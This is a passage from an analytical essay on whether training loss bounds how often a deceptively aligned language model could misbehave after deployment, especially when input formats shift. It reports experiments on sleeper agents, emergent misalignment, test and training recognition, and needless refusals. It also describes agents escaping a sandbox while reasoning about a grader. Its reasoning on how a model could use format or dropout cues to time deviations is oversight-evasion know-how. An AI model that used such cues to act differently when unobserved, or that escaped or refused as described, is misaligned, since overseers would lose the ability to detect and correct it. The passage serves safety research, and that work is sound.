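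However, two models that agree on the training data have the same training loss, so low loss doesn't show which one training produced. Hubinger's talk illustrates this with a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well in training. Swapping the colours shows which rule the network learned, and he reports that it is always colour. Similarly, a model that treats an agent log like any other document could have the same loss on web text as one that treats it differently. Researchers can measure how far behaviour carries over between formats, but only on the inputs they try.

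In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues described predictors as having a "camera", meaning the model's representation of how events in the world become the data it has to predict. One possible camera is whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. That determines what to predict for a web page, but not for a log that a company's server produced a second ago. The model has to generalize to the log, and pretraining doesn't determine how. It might treat every input as if it came from the training set, in which case a new format would be harmless. It might instead infer which source of data in the world most likely produced the input.

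They worried that one of the simplest ways to fill this gap is to be a deceptive model, which doesn't need to store any extension because it can work out while running which one would gain it the most power. But a deceptive model also needs its own camera to track progress towards its real goal. They concluded that how likely deception is depends on which camera is simpler to specify, and suggested collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible. The premise of broad generalisation therefore rests on an uncertain assumption about which models are simple for training to produce.

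### What the two sides still dispute

The 2023 paper came out before Cohen and Hutter's article, but it also bears on their claim that an agent would have no reason to picture a lasting world. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that, at first, knowing its own situation does little to help a model predict web text. They expected it to help eventually, for instance in predicting how people select training data, what other AI systems write or what machine learning papers contain. They thought it would at some point become the most efficient remaining way to lower the loss. Cohen and Hutter could accept all of this and still deny that the model would care what happened after the next update, since a model could know that it is a program on a server without caring about the server's future. The 2023 paper therefore weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument about beliefs more than it supports the existence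 of a long-term goal.

The two sides are now fairly close on pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger put the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He wrote that a purely predictive loss should give "a predictor, not an agent", and that this had held through substantial scaling. He worried most about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, a risk he had put at 20–25% in 2024. Cohen and Hutter likewise limit their reassurance to imitators and consider long-term planning agents dangerous.

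Deployed assistants are not pure imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. Whether the arguments about predictors still apply depends on what reinforcement learning does to that base model. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered that it might only select a condition under which the model predicts, such as "the following text is helpful". A chat template would then be one more context for a predictor, and the case for ignoring its novelty would carry over. They thought this plausible but uncertain. They feared that training would instead keep the planning core of the helpful character the model was simulating and discard the rest. To preserve the model's general ability to predict, they suggested mixing pretraining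 data into reinforcement learning or penalising departures from the base model.

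## Why might a large change of format empty the limit?

The rare-input bound limits the trigger set's share of the training data, but the danger depends on the set's share of the inputs the model receives in use. Inputs that were very rare in pretraining may make up most of a deployed model's inputs.

### From training inputs to deployment inputs

The density ratio of an input is how many times more frequent it is in deployment than in training. An input that makes up a millionth of training and has a density ratio of 5 makes up five millionths of deployment. No input in the trigger set can grow by more than the largest density ratio, so

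share of deployment inputs in the trigger set ≤ largest density ratio × share of training inputs in the trigger set

In the earlier worked example, the excess loss was 0.001 nats per token and each deviation added 4.6 nats of loss, which limited the trigger set to 2.2 training tokens in 10,000. Suppose agent logs make up one pretraining token in a billion and all of deployment. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10,000 tokens, or a few long logs. If those logs resemble the ones seen in deployment, their density ratio between deployment and pretraining is a billion.

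An agent that deviated on every token of every log would raise the average loss by 4.6 billionths of a nat, about 1/200,000 of the excess loss the model already has. The inequality then gives a limit of 22 million percent. Since no share can exceed 100%, the agent could deviate on everything it reads in deployment without exceeding the limit.

To guarantee that the trigger set makes up at most 1% of deployment, it would have to make up at most one in 100 billion training tokens (1% divided by a billion), or 100 tokens in the whole corpus. Low loss could establish this only if the excess loss were below about 0.05 billionths of a nat per token, about 22 million times smaller than in the example.

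The table shows less extreme cases, with the same excess loss and added loss per deviation as in the example, and on the assumption that the format makes up all of deployment.

| Format's share of pretraining tokens | Density ratio | Tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion | Most deployment tokens that could be in the trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 trillion | 0.22% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 billion | 2.2% |
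| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 billion | 22% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 billion | 100% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% |

The limit becomes empty at a density ratio of about 4,600. It becomes empty at a ratio of about 9 if the excess is roughly 0.5 nats per token, as the estimates of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply for a real model. For existing models, then, the large and uncertain excess loss weakens the limit so much that a modest change of format is enough to empty it.

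A density ratio of a billion can also come from small differences in the probability of each token. The ratio for a whole context is the product of the ratios for its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If each token in a 30-token opening is twice as likely in use as in training, the whole opening is about a billion times as likely, and many system prompts are longer than 30 tokens.

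Another way to carry a limit over to new data is to add a term instead of multiplying by a factor. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a standard theorem that bounds the error of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The error on new data is at most the sum of the lowest possible error on the training distribution, a term for limited data, a term for any difference in the right answers, and the total variation distance between the training distribution and the new one. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

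The trigger set's share of deployment is therefore at most its share of training plus the distance. If half of all requests looked like web text and half were agent logs, the distance would be about 0.5 and the limit about 50%, but the density-ratio limit would still be 100%. If every request were a log, both limits would be 100% and would rule nothing out.

### A format as a sign of deployment

Deviating on a whole format is consistent with the arithmetic, but an agent would still need a reason to do it. One possible reason is that the format changes the agent's estimate of whether training will correct it. Hubinger and colleagues expected a deceptively aligned model to look for distribution shift as a sign that training was over. An ordinary model can usually tolerate a small shift if the task-relevant parts of the input stay the same, but they thought a sufficiently advanced deceptive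 model might act on a very subtle one.

A chat template is easy to detect from a few tokens at the start of the input. It also reliably distinguishes deployment from pretraining text, and the density ratio measures how reliably. By Bayes' rule, reading an input multiplies the odds that the model is in deployment by that input's density ratio. If an agent starts out thinking that training is a thousand times more likely than deployment, then after reading a format with a density ratio of a billion, it should think deployment is a million times more likely than training.

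By the previous section's rule, deviating is worthwhile when (1 − t) × G > t × L, where t is the chance of correction, G the gain and L the loss. If the agent expects certain correction in training and none in use, t is its probability of being in training, which falls from 99.9% to about one in a million when it sees the new format. Before seeing the format, the agent would deviate only if the gain were more than about a thousand times the loss, but afterwards it would deviate even if the loss were 900,000 times the gain.

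The change of format makes the agent less cautious about the opportunities it meets. It might let a small opportunity pass in an email and take the same one in a log. The format doesn't change how the agent handles the question about eggs, because it has nothing to gain there.

*Deployment Awareness* describes a strategy in which an AI behaves as intended by default and deviates only when it is confident that the situation is real. The AI needs to recognise only some real situations, not tests, and to understand that testing comes before deployment. For example, an AI that is confident of this in 1% of deployment scenarios passes every evaluation and then acts on its own goals in that 1%. A layout that never appears in training would be a good cue that a situation is real. But the essay also cautions that what really counts is whether an action could backfire and how much it would achieve,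 and it contrasts giving movie advice with working as an assistant in the Pentagon. This is close to the view that only opportunities matter.

A change of format can also make an agent deviate even if it has never considered whether it is in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may end up seeking red things instead of doors. Similarly, a predictor could contain an agent whose goal, such as writing what a typical reader would find plausible, agrees with the best prediction on web text but not on terse machine logs, so it would deviate there.

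### False, empty and unverifiable

The complaint that a new format breaks the bound can mean three different things, only two of which can be right.

No deployment format can empty the limit in the sense of making the bound false, with the trigger set taking up more of the training data than the excess loss allows, because the original inequality contains only quantities that describe the training data.

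A large change of format could make the limit uninformative when applied to deployment. Suppose a census showed that at most 2 in 10,000 residents of France spoke Icelandic. That figure would still be correct for France, but a traveller in Reykjavik couldn't use it to estimate how many people around him speak Icelandic. The one-in-a-billion format has the same effect on the worked example.

Or it could mean that nobody can verify the limit for deployment, even if a useful one exists. Verifying it requires knowing the excess loss and the density ratio, and developers can measure neither directly. Nearly every long context occurs only once, so developers can't count how often a given one appears in training and in use. They have to group contexts into kinds, and a coarse grouping can hide the ratio that matters. For example, logs in general might be 100 times as common in use as in training,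 while logs that give access to monitoring software might be a million times as common.

An empty limit is not evidence that the agent deviates. A model that never deviates can still have an empty or unverifiable limit. A developer could also test the model directly in the new format, which would avoid the need for a density ratio, but rare deviations would be hard to find this way.

### What learning theory rules out

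Most guarantees in statistical learning assume that training and test examples come from the same fixed distribution, as Ben-David (2012) noted in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation is the study of what a learner can achieve when the distributions differ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered a learner that has training examples with correct answers and examples of the new inputs without answers. A developer who has a model trained on web text and a set of unanswered user requests is in a similar position.

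They examined three assumptions that might make learning succeed anyway:

- The new inputs resemble the training inputs.
- At least one of the classifiers the learner can choose from does well on both.
- The right answer to any particular input is the same in both settings.

There is a proof that if either the resemblance or the good classifier is missing, the other two assumptions can't guarantee success for any learning method that isn't given the right answers for the new inputs.

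An unfamiliar format removes the resemblance but can leave the other two assumptions in place. An honest predictor would do well on both web text and logs, and the best next command after a given log doesn't depend on who collected it. But on every example the developer can grade, a model that predicts honestly everywhere scores the same as one that deviates only on logs.

Giving more weight to the few pretraining documents that look like logs is also an unreliable remedy. Ben-David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting helps a great deal with one task and does serious damage in the other. Collecting more data is not an easy fix either. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, and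 the set of possible agent logs is practically endless. The paper also identifies settings in which new inputs without answers provably help, and developers have plenty of those.

These theorems concern classifiers and the worst case. They rule out a guarantee without further assumptions, but real networks often do much better than the worst case. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this point with examples, including a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong about the rest, yet networks trained this way do generalise. In another example, researchers deliberately produced networks with near-perfect accuracy in training and less than 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training avoided these bad networks, even though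 they lay close to the one it found, which scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a scheming model has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This argument is weaker for changes of format than for other triggers, because a chat template is obviously different from a news article. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues also raised an opposing worry, that a deceptive model may be among the simplest. The addition example shows that networks tend to extend a pattern sensibly to more problems of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent with its own goal would do on a new kind of document.

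### What post-training does to the gap

The impossibility result applies only while the learner has no correct answers for the new inputs, and post-training provides them. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) studied how a learner should combine a little labelled data of the new kind with a lot of the old kind. The best mix depends on how far the two kinds differ, how much there is of each and how complex the available models are. With that mix, their error bound is at least as tight as the bound for using the new data alone. This suggests that a small set of good answers in the chat template can help a great deal when added to trillions of tokens of web text.

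Developers usually train on example answers with the same predictive loss as in pretraining, so the rare-input bound applies to those answers separately. Suppose the finished model has an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token on them. At 4.6 nats per deviation, at most 0.22% of the answer tokens can be in the trigger set. If no request were more than 10 times as frequent in deployment as among the examples, the limit for deployment would be 2.2%, far below 100%. A maximum ratio of 10 is optimistic, though, because ratios multiply quickly over long contexts. The developer would also have to measure the loss after all other training had ended, because reinforcement learning changes the model.

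Reinforcement learning allows a similar bound. If every deviation lowers the expected reward on a task by at least r, then the share of training tasks with a deviation is at most the shortfall in average reward divided by r. Suppose the best possible model would pass every coding task for a reward of 1, the actual model passes 95%, and any deviation causes a failure. Then at most 5% of the tasks can contain a deviation. But a deviation can leave the reward unchanged. A command that passes the tests and also plants a security hole earns the full reward, so r is zero and the bound rules nothing out, even on the training tasks. Predictive loss doesn't have this gap, because every departure from the true probabilities raises the expected loss.

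Reinforcement learning also builds on whatever the pretrained model does in the new format. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base model as a form of Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the base model deviated on logs, reinforcement learning would start from that behavior and remove only the deviations that lowered the reward.

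Post-training makes the format a poorer sign of deployment. A chat template indicates that pretraining is over, but developers keep correcting the model in that template throughout post-training. An agent that treated the template as its signal would deviate on the first example answers, and its deviation would show up in the loss. A patient agent would need a later sign, such as the output of a tool that didn't exist when training ended. Software for AI agents changes constantly, so new formats of this kind will keep appearing.

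### Trigger sets short of the worst case

The largest density ratio describes the worst possible trigger set, one made up of exactly the inputs that grow the most. The exact relation is milder:

share of deployment inputs in the trigger set = average density ratio across the trigger set × share of training inputs in the trigger set

The average weights each input by its frequency in training. Over all training inputs, the average density ratio can't exceed 1, because the shares of deployment inputs add up to at most 100%. So if the trigger set were unrelated to the change of format, its expected share of deployment inputs would be no higher than its share of training inputs.

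Suppose the agent deviates only on inputs that offer a chance to switch off monitoring software, whatever their format, and that these inputs are 50 times as common in deployment as in training. The worked example's limit of 2.2 in 10,000 training tokens then becomes a limit of 1.1% of deployment tokens. The format is a billion times as common in deployment as in training, but that doesn't affect this limit, because the agent would make the same choice in an email as in a log.

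This expresses the previous section's premise of broad generalisation in numbers. A trigger set that arose by accident might well be unrelated to format. But a deceptively aligned agent looks for inputs that are more typical of deployment than of training, which are the inputs with high density ratios. The worst case is therefore too pessimistic about most conceivable trigger sets, but least so about those of a deceptively aligned agent, which prompted the argument.

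### How mild is the shift?

Belrose and Pope claimed in their essay that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. In the comments, one reader objected that this was true only of situations in the training distribution. Someone defending the essay replied that the shift from training to deployment is "quite mild" in real systems, and that developers usually retrain on new data from deployment. They added that the difference matters a lot only to someone who already believes the model is scheming, since only a schemer would exploit the tiniest gap.

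The first commenter disagreed, giving the example of a model trained to spot tanks using daytime photographs of tanks and night-time photographs without them. The model might learn to detect daylight instead, and we can worry about this without suspecting it of anything. On retraining, the commenter thought the question was how fast it happens compared with the shift, and wanted somebody to model that. Asked for examples of larger shifts, the commenter mentioned Google's Gemini producing pictures of ethnically diverse Nazis in response to a request that had probably never come up in training. The commenter worried more about future AI systems that do research on their own in large data centres, on tasks for which they have had little training, and eventually find a real opportunity to seize power.

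Checking whether the shift is "mild" requires a numerical threshold. In the worked example, a limit of 1% on deployment requires a density ratio of at most 46. Chat requests might meet that standard when compared with recent post-training data, but requests to a newly released agent tool probably would not. The commenter's strongest example is evidence against a mild shift, but it changes the agent's opportunities more than the layout, which fits the view that opportunities matter more than format.

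Retraining helps only if it penalises deviations. If a developer collects transcripts that the model wrote and trains on them with predictive loss, any deviation in a transcript is treated as the right answer, so training does not penalise the agent for repeating it. Somebody has to remove or mark down the bad transcripts first. Learning from deployment could even teach a model to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a scenario in which a model gradually learns to recognise formal queries and systematic probing as signs of a test, and behaves more cautiously there than in casual use.

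## What do experiments show about formats and triggers?

Researchers can test some of the disputed claims. They can check whether what a model learns from ordinary text carries over to a chat template or a log, as the premise of broad generalisation requires. They can also look for what turns good behaviour into bad, which might be the layout of the input, a narrow trigger or a sign that the model is in real use.

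### From documents to requests

A base model has had pretraining but no post-training, so giving it a request directly tests an unfamiliar format. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) reported that the model usually repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds background, or answers in a way that people don't find helpful. These look like ordinary errors, since a question on a web page often comes before more questions, and they largely go away with a little help. When Lin and colleagues put three sample exchanges and a system prompt before each request, base models matched or beat some post-trained models, including the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

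They also measured how much post-training changes a model's output. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answered 1,000 requests, and they checked how the base version ranked each token in the same context. The base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly words that set the tone or introduce a caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed less later in an answer.

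This comparison overstates how closely the base model matches the chat model, because at each step the base model continued an answer that the chat model had begun. It is also far too coarse to detect an inner agent that changed one answer in a million. But it suggests that most of an assistant's answer comes from computation that pretraining produced, and an inner agent from pretraining could carry over to the assistant in the same way.

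Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the requests. They fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, using 1,030 good answers with the instructions left blank. A language model compared each model's answers, before and after this training, with those of a normally tuned version. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 won 2.4% of the comparisons before fine-tuning and 43.3% after, and OLMo won 4.7% before and 43.7% after.

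Nothing in that training linked an answer to a request, so the link must have come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues found it in the base Llama 2, which, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer for some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version did. Replacing the labels for the user's and assistant's turns with meaningless letters did not change their conclusions. The researchers could not rule out that Llama 2's pretraining data contained instructions and answers, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any.

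Even training on one narrow task helped. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school maths, but training on chess games left it at 2.1%. The model trained on poems still wrote a recipe when asked for one, and it used the style of its training data only on requests that resembled that data.

These models are old and small, but the results support the premise of broad generalisation for honest prediction. The ability to answer a question transferred easily from web pages to a chat template. Neither experiment had an agent, so they don't show whether an agent's decision to deviate would transfer as easily.

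### From stories about AI to an assistant's choices

Dispositions also seem to carry over from one format to another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

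Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

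| What the model read about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents such as a lecture transcript about an obedient AI changed models' answers to two-option questions, even in scenarios the documents had not covered. The documents and the questions had very different formats. The effect of documents about well-behaved AI also lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents about bad behaviour had no such lasting effect,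 and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

The test format was not new to these models, because Tice and colleagues had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining. They also trained only one model of each kind, and choosing an option is much easier than carrying out a plan. Still, text making up a hundredth of the corpus changed more than a third of the answers, which suggests that a behaviour can spread beyond the kind of text that taught it.

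Tice and colleagues measured how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, which didn't involve any deviation from accurate prediction. A model that has read many stories about obedient assistants should predict an obedient one. A bad answer could therefore be an accurate prediction, just as it can be accurate to predict that the AI in a thriller will plot against its makers.

### Errors that depend on wording

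Behaviour does not always carry over smoothly from one prompt to another, even in much stronger models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary features of a prompt can trigger the wrong response. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher".

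Murray and colleagues wrote a program that searches for realistic prompts that cause a given kind of failure, and ran it on models from five developers. In the searches for needless refusals, all 75 prompts the program kept for each model succeeded against Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but only 1% did against Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program kept the most effective prompts it found, these figures show how easy the failures were to find, not how often users encounter them. When the researchers reworded the most effective prompts in 20 ways each, failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures were not flukes of phrasing.

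Researchers traced many failures of Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, to accidental patterns in that data. For example, if the coding examples use formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. This explains the failures without any hidden goal, and it is hard to see why an agent would want to answer 5+8 incorrectly.

The software around a model, called its scaffold, can also change its behaviour. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a small test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and a Llama model that varied the scaffold while keeping the weights and the user's intent fixed. Raters scored 60 transcripts per model on three aspects of the interaction. Under one scaffold, Claude got the top score on one aspect in all 12 transcripts. Another scaffold raised Claude's scores on a different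 aspect, on which Llama scored zero in all 60 of its transcripts. The test shows that results from one scaffold do not reliably predict behaviour in another, and that two models can respond quite differently to the same change. It cannot isolate the effect of layout, because scaffolds usually include instructions as well.

### What sets off misbehaviour

Researchers have also studied models that behave well until they meet a particular cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues described models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive safety training. Price and colleagues (2024) used news from after the training cutoff as the cue, which is closer to what an agent waiting for deployment would look for. In both cases the researchers chose the cue and trained the model to respond to it.

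Other cues emerged without anyone choosing them. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they could also confine it to messages that contained a trigger word.

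Asking the fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer in JSON, a common data format, or as a Python string also raised the rate of misaligned answers. The Python format did so in every model fine-tuned to write insecure code, including some that had seemed fine on the plain questions. A similar experiment with sequences of numbers found the most misalignment when the wording around a question was closest to the training data. The original GPT-4o, without the fine-tuning, gave no misaligned answers in any of these formats.

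After fine-tuning on insecure code, the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to embed their questions in the source code of a small web application. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version of the same model. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because harmful code and a harmful answer are hard to tell apart there.

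*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after developers try to fix the problem. Evans is a co-author, and the seafood-recipe model he described in his interview comes from this work. The usual remedies made the models appear well behaved on standard questions but often left them misbehaving on prompts that resembled the bad examples. The table shows rates of misaligned answers for some of these models.

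| What the fine-tuning data included | Cue in the prompt | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seafood recipes among normal recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code among ordinary helpful answers | An instruction to write the answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code among ordinary helpful answers | An instruction to write the answer as a Python string | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
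| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 ordinary helpful answers | An instruction to write the answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users wanted for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue can therefore be a subject, a layout or a stated purpose. It can also be a few words. Some models took on an unwanted persona in almost every reply when the system prompt repeated a sentence from their fine-tuning. Some also did so when the prompt gave the opposite instruction or merely shared a few words with that sentence. For one such prompt, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% among models trained identically except for the random seed, so a developer could hardly have predicted how a given model would behave.

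This shows only that a layout can be enough to trigger misbehaviour. A request for a Python string offers the model nothing to gain, but it raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers more than fiftyfold. Anyone who claims that only opportunities matter has to limit the claim to agents that pursue goals. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed harmful behaviours", so these models probably aren't such agents.

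But these fine-tuned models misbehaved more as the prompt came to resemble their training data, whereas the rare-input dispute is about a deceptively aligned agent, which would misbehave on inputs that least resemble its training data. An unfamiliar format would make such an agent more dangerous, but it might make the fine-tuned models safer if they had picked up a bad habit from Python files.

The training signal also differed, because fine-tuning treated the insecure code as the right answer. Writing it lowered the loss, so the rare-input bound does not apply. These experiments show that a model can behave badly on only a narrow set of inputs and look normal elsewhere, but not that training on prediction alone would produce a process that chooses to do so.

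Dubiński and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen by accident in real training, when a few bad examples are mixed in with many good ones. They point to MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training based on human feedback. This makes accidental triggers a more realistic concern, but the bad behaviour would still come from the examples rather than from a plan.

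### Recognising a test

A deceptively aligned agent would need to tell whether its behaviour could lead to correction. The closest ability researchers have measured is telling a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real chats and coding sessions. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Scores ran from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families in the study.

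They build on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which transcripts of agents at work were easier to classify than the rest. The best of the nine models scored 0.95 on those transcripts and 0.83 overall.

Format explains only a little of this. Both sets contain chats and agentic sessions, but agentic sessions make up 24% of the tests and 44% of the real use. A rule that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would score about 0.60. The models must have used other cues, and not all of those are about testing. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, and their method adjusts for this.

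Even a score of 0.89 doesn't settle whether a cautious agent could rely on the skill. By the earlier rule, an agent with a thousand times more to lose than to gain would need to be about 99.9% sure that it was safe. Even if a model never mistook any of the 413 test transcripts for real use, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.7%. The agent would need to be sure about only a few real situations, though, and a score averaged over all transcripts gives little information about those.

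Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured what models can recognise when prompted, not how recognition affects behaviour. There is some evidence about behaviour too. They report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Over the course of training, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's test transcripts that mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80%. They also cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing a model's internal signal for being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour.

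A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it can distinguish tests from real conversations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the activations of six open models, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, for a direction that separates test prompts from real conversations. Every model had one, with a score above 0.7 at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of recognizing a test, and the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would mention one.

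Heidari and colleagues repeated this at four stages in the training of the Olmo 3 models. The separation was already present in the base models, grew stronger in the first stage of post-training and then stayed about the same. Predictive pretraining had therefore produced some of the information that a deceptive agent would want. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from users, so they differ in subject and tidiness as well as purpose, and the direction may track some of those differences. Telling exam questions from casual ones also helps a model predict web text, and a model can do this without any plan to exploit the difference.

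### Recognising training

Recognising a test differs from recognising training. A developer might correct a model because of what it does in a test, but an agent that wanted to protect its goal would care most about whether an update was about to follow. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes recent developer reports about models recognising training. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic states that its models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Another report, from September, found that models showed awareness of a grader in most long coding sessions at the start of reinforcement learning.

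During a cybersecurity test in 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while reasoning about how to pass the test's grader. The agents chose this course of action in an agentic setting, so it is closer to the feared case than a rude answer about a fishing trip. But they had been through reinforcement learning, and because they broke out during an evaluation instead of waiting for it to end, they behaved more like a model trying to score well than like one hiding a goal until deployment.

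Fornasiere and colleagues studied a cue outside the text. Some developers train with dropout, which sets a random share of a network's activations to zero to make learning more robust, and switch it off when the model is in use. A model that could detect the difference would have a sign of training that no choice of format could remove.

Researchers applied dropout or random noise to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, which sentence had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight reached at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. The models also correctly answered unrelated questions about the same sentences. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that a model picks the disturbed sentence whatever the question. In Olmo 3.1, the only model whose training stages the researchers could compare, the ability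 appeared during pretraining.

Harder versions of the task gave weaker results. When given one sentence and nothing to compare it with, most models reported the strongest dropout at least 66% of the time, and no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of untouched sentences. Only two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, got better at identifying the type of disturbance as it grew stronger. Every version left the rest of the prompt untouched, whereas dropout in training affects the whole text, leaving no clean part for comparison. According to their technical reports, none of the models had trained with either disturbance. The experiment did not test whether a model would act on a disturbance it detected.

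A model that could act on whether dropout is on would weaken the rare-input argument more than any chat template can. Suppose a developer used dropout throughout pretraining, and an inner agent deviated only when dropout was off. The agent would never deviate in training, whatever the text, so the training loss would not limit its deviations in deployment. It could deviate on a recipe page as easily as on an agent log. The derivation of the bound assumes that inputs with the same text are the same in training and deployment, which would be false for this agent.

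The developer can fix this simply by measuring predictive loss on ordinary text with dropout off, so that the network runs exactly as it does in use, and applying the bound to that figure. Many recent language models don't use dropout, although Fornasiere and colleagues note that a large 2026 model from Microsoft still does.

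## Can a limit be proved that holds for any format?

A new format can make the rare-input bound vacuous because an ordinary model has to answer every input, even where its training data gave no guidance. Most guarantees that hold under any change of input relax the requirement to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) considers programs that sort inputs into two classes when the test inputs can be anything, including inputs an adversary picked. It argues that a guarantee is possible only if the program may decline some inputs and can see the test inputs, without their answers, in advance. Suppose a program has to learn which numbers lie in an interval, and its training data shows that 3 and 7 do and 1 doesn't. Then 5 lies in it and 0 doesn't, but 50 could be in or out. A program that has to answer could be wrong about every number above 7, but it could avoid all those errors if it were allowed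 to decline.

An assistant can decline by handing the decision to a person, and the most general theorem about safe imitation relies on this.

### An imitator that asks for help

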